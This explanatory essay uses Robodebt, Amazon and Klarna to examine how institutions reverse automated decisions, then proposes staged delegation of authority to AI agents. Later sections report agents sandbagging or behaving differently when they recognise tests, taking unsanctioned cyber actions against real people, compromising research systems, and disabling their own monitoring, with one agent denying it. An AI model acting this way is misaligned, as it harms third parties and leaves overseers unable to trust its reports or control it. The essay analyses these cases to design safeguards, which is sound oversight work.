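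A hypothetical student works for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. In the other 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time. Under simplified benefit rules, she may earn $150 a fortnight before her payment falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would be entitled to only $75, so the software finds an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received the benefit. It raises a debt of $5,525 and can add a 10% penalty, though she owes nothing.

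Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who reported to the commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The software applied its rule correctly, so fixing bugs would not have prevented the debts that averaging produced.

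### Five years of warnings

After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

By then, officials had already received several warnings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes these warnings and the later ones.

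| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, doubt that averaging is lawful. In a Human Services analysis, over 95% of averaged debts differ from manual calculations | Human Services leaves averaging out of the proposal that goes to cabinet |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot don't respond, so averaging would decide most cases | Staff draft a brief for the head of the department, but a manager holds it back |
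| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging alone is not enough evidence of a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor changes its method |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises that the method is not permissible | Social Services pays the bill and leaves the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that a recipient who has gone to court has a good case | Human Services takes five months to brief the Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser |
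| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone can't establish a debt | The minister announces an end to such debts eight weeks later |

The department restored a human step in early 2017, when it required staff to act before the system calculated an averaged debt. But over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations. A whistle-blower had complained that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

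Robodebt recipients needed someone who could investigate and reject the scheme's calculation. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but that isn't quite enough, because people handled the cases in 2015 and the scheme still averaged incomes.

Most of the reviews came after the problems were public. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so stopping at the start of 2017 would have prevented about four-fifths of them.

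The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The minister Bill Shorten, quoting the report, put the scheme's cost to the government at A$971 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been affected by the scheme and died by suicide. It was confident that there had been other such deaths.

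### Why complaints did not restore the check

Human Services treated each successful complaint as a problem with one file. When the tribunal set aside a debt, the department looked for other evidence about that person and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level rulings, so someone with the same problem couldn't easily learn that another recipient had won.

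Managers also measured the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A wrong debt counted as a saving unless the recipient disproved it. The department announced that about 80% of its first letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both sides overlooked the wrong debts caused by averaging, which were counted in the 80%.

Outside scrutiny failed partly because officials misled the people doing it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, asked about the scheme's legal basis. Social Services withheld its 2014 advice and later gave a false explanation of why the advice no longer mattered. The Ombudsman accepted the department's assurances, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. In 2019 the head of Human Services persuaded him to drop a section on legality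 from a second report.

In March 2026, Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC, published its investigation of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled Social Services officers who were preparing the cabinet proposal (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, NACC, 2026). The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

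Many employees knew about the errors, so deception doesn't explain everything. SBS reports that a public service inquiry blamed intimidating senior leaders, under whom staff felt unable to raise risks and criticism looked like an attempt to delay government policy.

Two recipients eventually forced the department to address the issue by going to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, which helped it avoid a ruling on averaging. By the time it had to answer the second case, the Solicitor-General's opinion had left it without an arguable defence.

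### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly tightened its review of AI-assisted code within days of software failures. In early March 2026 its shopping site went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, describes a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted code change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes, among other causes.

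Amazon disputes most of this. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed this approval. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since an engineer who follows wrong advice from an AI tool may cause an "AI-assisted" failure without using any AI-written code. But they conflict on the rule, unless Treadwell proposed it and Amazon never adopted it, or it applied only to some teams. Publishing the incident reports and the approval settings would settle the matter.

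The March reports also don't establish how long the rule lasted or whether engineers ever had to follow it. *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the US political blog Legal Insurrection, describes a temporary programme. If the approval rule was part of that programme, it could have expired by June, but a single blog post is weak evidence.

A fast response can also be wrong. If Amazon is right about the causes, having senior engineers review AI-written code would not have prevented any of these outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that Amazon wants this extra oversight from a smaller workforce.

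### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course about 15 months after it announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11. Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents.

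In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person (Fortune, 2025, citing his interview with Bloomberg). He suggested that the cuts had led to "lower quality" service, according to The Independent. He denied that Klarna was reversing its policy on AI, according to *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025).

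Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company still outsourced work to a few thousand human agents, whom it hoped to replace with remote workers it was testing in a pilot. The pilot would mainly have changed which people answered customers. Klarna's promise that anyone could reach a person was a more relevant change, because it let the customer decide when the chatbot had failed. Even so, commentators went further than Klarna did. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* describes a company "scrambling to rehire humans" and concludes that AI can't match people in such jobs.

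Klarna could not have detected poor service from its 2024 figures. A customer who gives up after two minutes shortens the average conversation and may never enquire again, so both measures can improve as service gets worse.

### Testing the obstacles

Institutions may find it hard to restore a check after the reviewers have left. Robodebt partly supports this. When the online system failed, Human Services needed people to answer recipients' calls. The government didn't want more permanent staff, so the department relied on short-term contracts and, from 2018, on workers from labour-hire companies, and bringing in those workers caused difficulties. The shortage made the scheme harder to run, but it doesn't explain why the scheme continued, because the department could have stopped raising averaged debts without hiring anyone.

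None of the three cases shows that fading skills delayed a reversal. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, raised concerns with her supervisor in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. She could still see what was wrong but had no power to change it. The colonoscopy studies do not settle whether people lose such skills, and the risk may be greater after ten years of automation than after one or two.

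Volume was less of an obstacle to returning decisions to officers at Robodebt than it seems, because the department had chosen to send 20,000 notices a week. No team of officers could have investigated that many cases, but the department could have gone back to investigating the 20,000 strongest cases a year. The commission thought those had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money. Software companies can't reduce volume as easily if they depend on the extra code that AI agents write. Volume is therefore a plausible obstacle to returning code review to humans, though Amazon's case doesn't test this.

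The cases fit the idea that institutions react more slowly when errors fall on people with little power. Amazon lost sales as soon as its checkout failed, and Klarna's customers could shop elsewhere. Robodebt's recipients depended on the department pursuing them, and the human services minister used information about some who complained to counter criticism in the media. But a government scheme differs from a company in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of power. Fast feedback also doesn't guarantee a fast reversal. Knight Capital was slow to reverse even though it was losing its own money by the minute.

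The remaining obstacle, which has the strongest evidence, is that the officials who would reverse a decision are often those who made it. The Royal Commission concluded that senior Human Services officials avoided independent legal advice because it would probably have confirmed that averaging was unlawful, with consequences for their careers. A new head of the department, who arrived in September 2017, repeatedly asked whether the scheme was lawful, and the department's chief lawyer assured her that it was. In the commission's view, an honest answer would have led people to ask why the lawyer had not given the same warning earlier. Changing the head of the department did little good while her information came from people with a past decision to defend.

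Siemiatkowski overcame this obstacle when he changed a policy he had promoted himself. He could present the change as better service, whereas ministers would have had to admit that the government had taken money unlawfully. They had also counted on the savings to help balance the budget.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal rulings, giving front-line staff better ways to report problems, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Terry Carney, who had criticised the scheme in his own rulings as a tribunal member, finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. An auditor could have found the averaging error in 2016, but the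 government's budget would still have depended on it.

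## How should authority be handed to AI agents in stages?

Robodebt's officials had no rule for when to stop the scheme, and those who could have stopped it had their own past decisions to defend. With staged delegation, an organisation can settle this in advance by writing down what an AI agent must do to gain authority, what would make it lose authority, and who may order either change.

### What earns promotion and what triggers demotion

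In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes detailed rules, organized into four tiers, for teams that share work with AI. In Tier 1, AI assists a person who does the work. In Tier 2, a person reviews everything the AI produces before delivery. In Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20%. In Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit it periodically.

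The tier depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed on that type of task. A new type of task starts as "Unproven" however capable the AI is in general, and its rating can rise only through evidence from lower tiers. If errors could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, even a task with a mature record goes no higher than Tier 2.

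*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes giving agents standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would receive permission only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent could pass on only the permissions that part needs.

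| | Bara | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What earns more authority | 3, 5 or 8 work cycles at the current tier, depending on the step, with few errors and no critical ones | A verified record, preferably for the specific kind of task |
| Who grants it | The team, at its regular review, if it has enough people for the new tier's checks | Whoever delegates the task, sometimes after an outside check |
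| What removes it | One critical error, two cycles above the error limit, or too few reviewers | A sudden drop in reputation, or suspicious behaviour |
| Who removes it | Any team member, without formal approval | Software, automatically |

Bara's demotion rule would have helped Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who saw Robodebt's errors but had no power to act on them. An organisation can also use automatic revocation, which is faster but works only for problems that the software measures.

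The promotion rule is weaker because it counts cycles instead of checked cases. In Bara's example, a team's AI writes five unit tests (small checks on pieces of code) per two-week cycle. Over eight cycles it would write 40, and people would check eight of them at a 20% sampling rate. Even if all eight were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate as high as 31%. Bara presents the thresholds as estimates and leaves field testing to future work. A team could fix the rule by requiring a minimum number of checked cases. Meta's RADAR does this in part by requiring a minimum number of landed changes.

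*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes four stages, from assistance to full autonomy under human governance. Each step would require evidence of safety, predictability and alignment with human intent. The process follows the example of self-driving cars, where drivers gave up control gradually. In the middle stages, people may stop supervising the system, as Uber's safety driver did with a car that mostly drove itself.

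### Why trust has to be granted task by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users (reported in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

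A single success rate for all tasks would hide this difference. At these rates, an agent given 90 monitoring tasks and 10 serving tasks would fail at three-quarters of the serving work but still succeed about 74% of the time overall, which would look like a reasonable basis for trusting it with either kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The same thing can happen unintentionally if people give an agent mostly easy work and then expand its authority based on its overall success rate.

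Success also depends on the length of the task. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. In October, they completed 46% and 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase may not be due entirely to better agents.

These percentages don't measure safety. An agent that gives up and asks for help fails the task but does little harm, whereas one that finishes it by switching off a security check might count as a success. A lab therefore needs to count harmful actions separately.

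The log also needs to record how much help the agent had. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If the log recorded only successes, the agent would get credit for the researchers' corrections, which is the masking problem Azevedo described.

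### A scheme for an agent that runs training experiments

A hypothetical AI lab has an agent that can propose, launch and monitor training runs. The lab starts 40 runs a day. Thirty cost less than $1,000 in computing time, six cost between $1,000 and $10,000, and four cost more.

The lab counts a serious error whenever the agent tries to launch a run that would break a data or security rule, damage another team's work, or cost far more than stated. An attempt counts even if a technical limit blocks it. The stages for launching runs are as follows:

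| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Reversibility required | Demotion trigger | Who owns the launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: the agent records what it would launch, and people decide without seeing it | Correct handling of past runs with known faults | None needed, since the agent can only read | A serious error restarts the count | The researcher in charge of the experiment |
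| Approval of every action | 300 shadow proposals without a serious error | People can stop any run and discard its results | One serious error | The researcher who approves the launch |
| Approval above a risk threshold of $1,000 | 600 more proposals without a serious error, and reviewers who catch at least 80% of planted faults | Smaller runs can't overwrite data or reach outside networks | One serious error, or an attempt to exceed the daily spending cap | The head of computing for smaller runs; the approving researcher for the rest |
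| Sampling review of runs up to $10,000 | 300 proposals between $1,000 and $10,000, and 300 randomly checked smaller runs, all without a serious error | The same limits, now applied to runs up to $10,000 | The same, or a backlog of unreviewed samples | The head of training for sampled runs; the approving researcher for larger ones |

Any researcher can immediately go back to requiring approval for every action the agent takes. Only the head of safety can give the agent more authority, because the people running experiments benefit from faster launches. Each stage also has a named owner, so a specific person is accountable for the decision.

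The record alone would not justify the third stage. About 450 of the 600 approved proposals would be for runs under $1,000. If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors and find none in those 450, the 3/n bound puts the error rate below about 0.8%. At 30 small runs a day, that could still mean one serious error every four working days. The lab can accept this only because errors on these runs cost little. The scheduling software enforces the $1,000 limit and a daily cap of $30,000, and the agent can't change either. Without the daily cap, an agent could split one expensive run into a hundred small ones.

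The third stage also produces the right evidence for deciding whether to move to the fourth. People still approve every run between $1,000 and $10,000, so they can see how the agent performs on exactly the runs that would no longer need approval. Meta's published results for RADAR didn't include this kind of evidence.

In the fourth stage, 36 runs a day proceed without prior approval, and people check a random 20% of them the next day. If the agent makes a serious error in 1% of runs, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the runs they check, they will find one about every 17 working days, during which the agent will have made about six. Blocked attempts are therefore a valuable extra signal, because the scheduling software records them immediately.

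The lab hands over monitoring separately from other decisions. It can let the agent pause runs well before letting it launch them, because a pause is reversible if the lab saves the run's state first. Only the engineer on duty, who owns the monitoring decision, can resume a paused run. A long record of watching healthy runs would be weak evidence that the agent can detect faults, so engineers introduce known faults into test runs and count how many it reports. If it misses more than one in ten, an engineer goes back to watching the runs directly.

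The agent can propose experiments from the start, because a bad proposal wastes little more than the time it takes to read. But people at the lab still choose the research direction, because it can take months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing, and the answer may remain a matter of opinion. Bara's framework would also keep a task whose results are this hard to check at the lowest tier.

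### The case against approving every action

Anthropic has argued that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Tomašev and colleagues give a reason to expect this: reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between tasks overloads people, so they become a bottleneck and stop detecting errors reliably. They suggest that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should skip elaborate delegation procedures.

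The volume of agent work strengthens the argument. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If checking an agent's work took only a quarter as long as the work itself, reviewing all of it would fill 78% of the researchers' time, so they would probably skim.

This is a convincing argument against permission prompts for every command, but the lab's scheme doesn't use them. Its reviewers approve whole launches, which they can assess by asking what the run will do, what it will cost and what data it uses. The argument is much less convincing for the four runs a day that cost over $10,000, since few people would consider a ten-minute check of such a run needless.

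The stage in which people approve everything is also temporary. At 40 runs a day it lasts 15 working days, and its main purpose is to collect evidence. Even in that time, reviewers may get used to approving launches and stop reading them, so the scheme requires planted faults. Bara also recommends planting errors for experienced teams, but admits that such checks may be among the first things a team drops under pressure. If promotion depends on the results, a team that wants faster launches has a reason to keep the checks.

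### What makes an agent's record hard to trust

**New versions.** The lab's agent would need about 73 working days, or three and a half months, to go from shadow operation to sampling review. If the lab replaces the underlying model every three months and restarts the record each time, the agent will never reach sampling review. If the lab instead carries the whole record over to the new version, it will be relying on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

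A reasonable compromise is to run the new version on the logged cases, compare its choices with the old version's, and then return to human approval of every action, but for fewer cases than the old version needed. The replay may take only hours, but it covers only situations that the old version encountered. A new version that makes different choices early in a task will face later problems that aren't in the log. Changes to the agent's instructions or software tools can also alter its behaviour, so they should trigger at least a replay.

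The 3/n bound assumes that an agent makes errors at the same rate whether or not it is being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed. Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 2% of ordinary tasks but none in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognised all of 3,000 tests, it would pass every one, and the bound would wrongly put its rate of serious errors in ordinary work at 0.1% or less.

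Test results on new models can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, AISI published an investigation of why one of the models had done this. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Their better behaviour could reflect better training, recognition of the test, or both.

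The incident can't show how often agents do this in normal use, because the institute had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. But the institute's security team discovered the problem by noticing unusual data transfers, which shows the value of controls outside the agent. The limits on spending, data and network access in the lab's scheme also work even if the agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Reviewers can also plant faults in ordinary work instead of running a separate test, so that the test is harder to recognise.

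The lab could use a second AI to review launches, but the two agents may miss the same faults, so the lab would have to measure how much the reviewer adds. Suppose engineers plant 50 faults, and the launching agent and the reviewing agent each miss ten. If their mistakes were independent, about two faults would get past both. If they miss the same eight, the reviewer catches only two of the ten faults that the first agent missed, even though it catches 80% overall. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of agent makes such shared failures more likely. A model from another company may help, but the lab can confirm this only by counting the faults that both agents miss.

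An agent at an AI lab can have access to the systems that supervise it. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. They did this while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Whatever the cause, a lab can't rely on an agent's own reports as its track record, and needs the protected logs and separate agent accounts that Manji recommended.

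Some actions should therefore require human approval however good the agent's record is. In the lab's scheme, these include changes to the monitoring software, the tests used for promotion, and the agent's own permissions. A clean record can't justify dropping this requirement, because an error in one of these changes could make every later record look clean even if the agent had made mistakes.

Authority to train a successor should also be handed over in stages. If an agent prepares the training data for the next model and also writes the tests that model must pass, one mistaken assumption can affect both. The new model may then pass the tests and receive more authority because of a fault it inherited. People can prevent this by choosing some of the tests themselves and keeping the agent from accessing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues more broadly that securing and monitoring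 AI systems becomes much more important if they can fully build their own successors.

Better evaluation may help institutions decide when to give an agent more authority. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for testing whether AI systems reliably follow their intended goals. Labs can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said this monitoring is becoming less reliable (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A rule that grants authority mainly on the basis of an agent's stated reasoning could therefore become weaker as the agent becomes more capable.

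### What AI labs have committed to

OpenAI's September report states that people still set its research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". This is similar to the lab scheme's rule for large runs, but OpenAI's statement describes current practice and doesn't say what evidence would justify changing it. The company also promises to slow or stop development of systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard.

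OpenAI has already taken some authority back. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued under stronger controls.

In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing time for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed time. Demoting a model may therefore disrupt a lab's work less than the lab fears, although these figures don't measure the effect of delaying Astra itself.

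In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework. If the aspiration becomes a firm requirement, a run will stop by default unless the lab produces a new justification for continuing.

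OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes some of them. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

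Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. At its average pace, Knight Capital's faulty trading would have added about $86 million in unwanted positions in that time, and someone would still have had to know when to order the stop. A lab therefore also has to decide who may use the switch and on what evidence.

These commitments mainly concern where models can run and when work must stop. They are a sound basis for staged delegation because they limit the damage an agent can do while its record is short. They don't specify how many checked launches an agent needs before it can start a run without approval.

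Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's July version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. The threshold measures the combined effect of many agents, which a separate record for each agent would not show.

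Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks the company has already met it. She bases this on the policy's text and on a METR investigation that had close access to the company, though she did not take part in the investigation and speaks only for herself. This disagreement is a reason to let someone outside the company judge when it has crossed such a threshold. The lab's scheme does something similar on a smaller scale by not letting the people who run the experiments decide on promotion.
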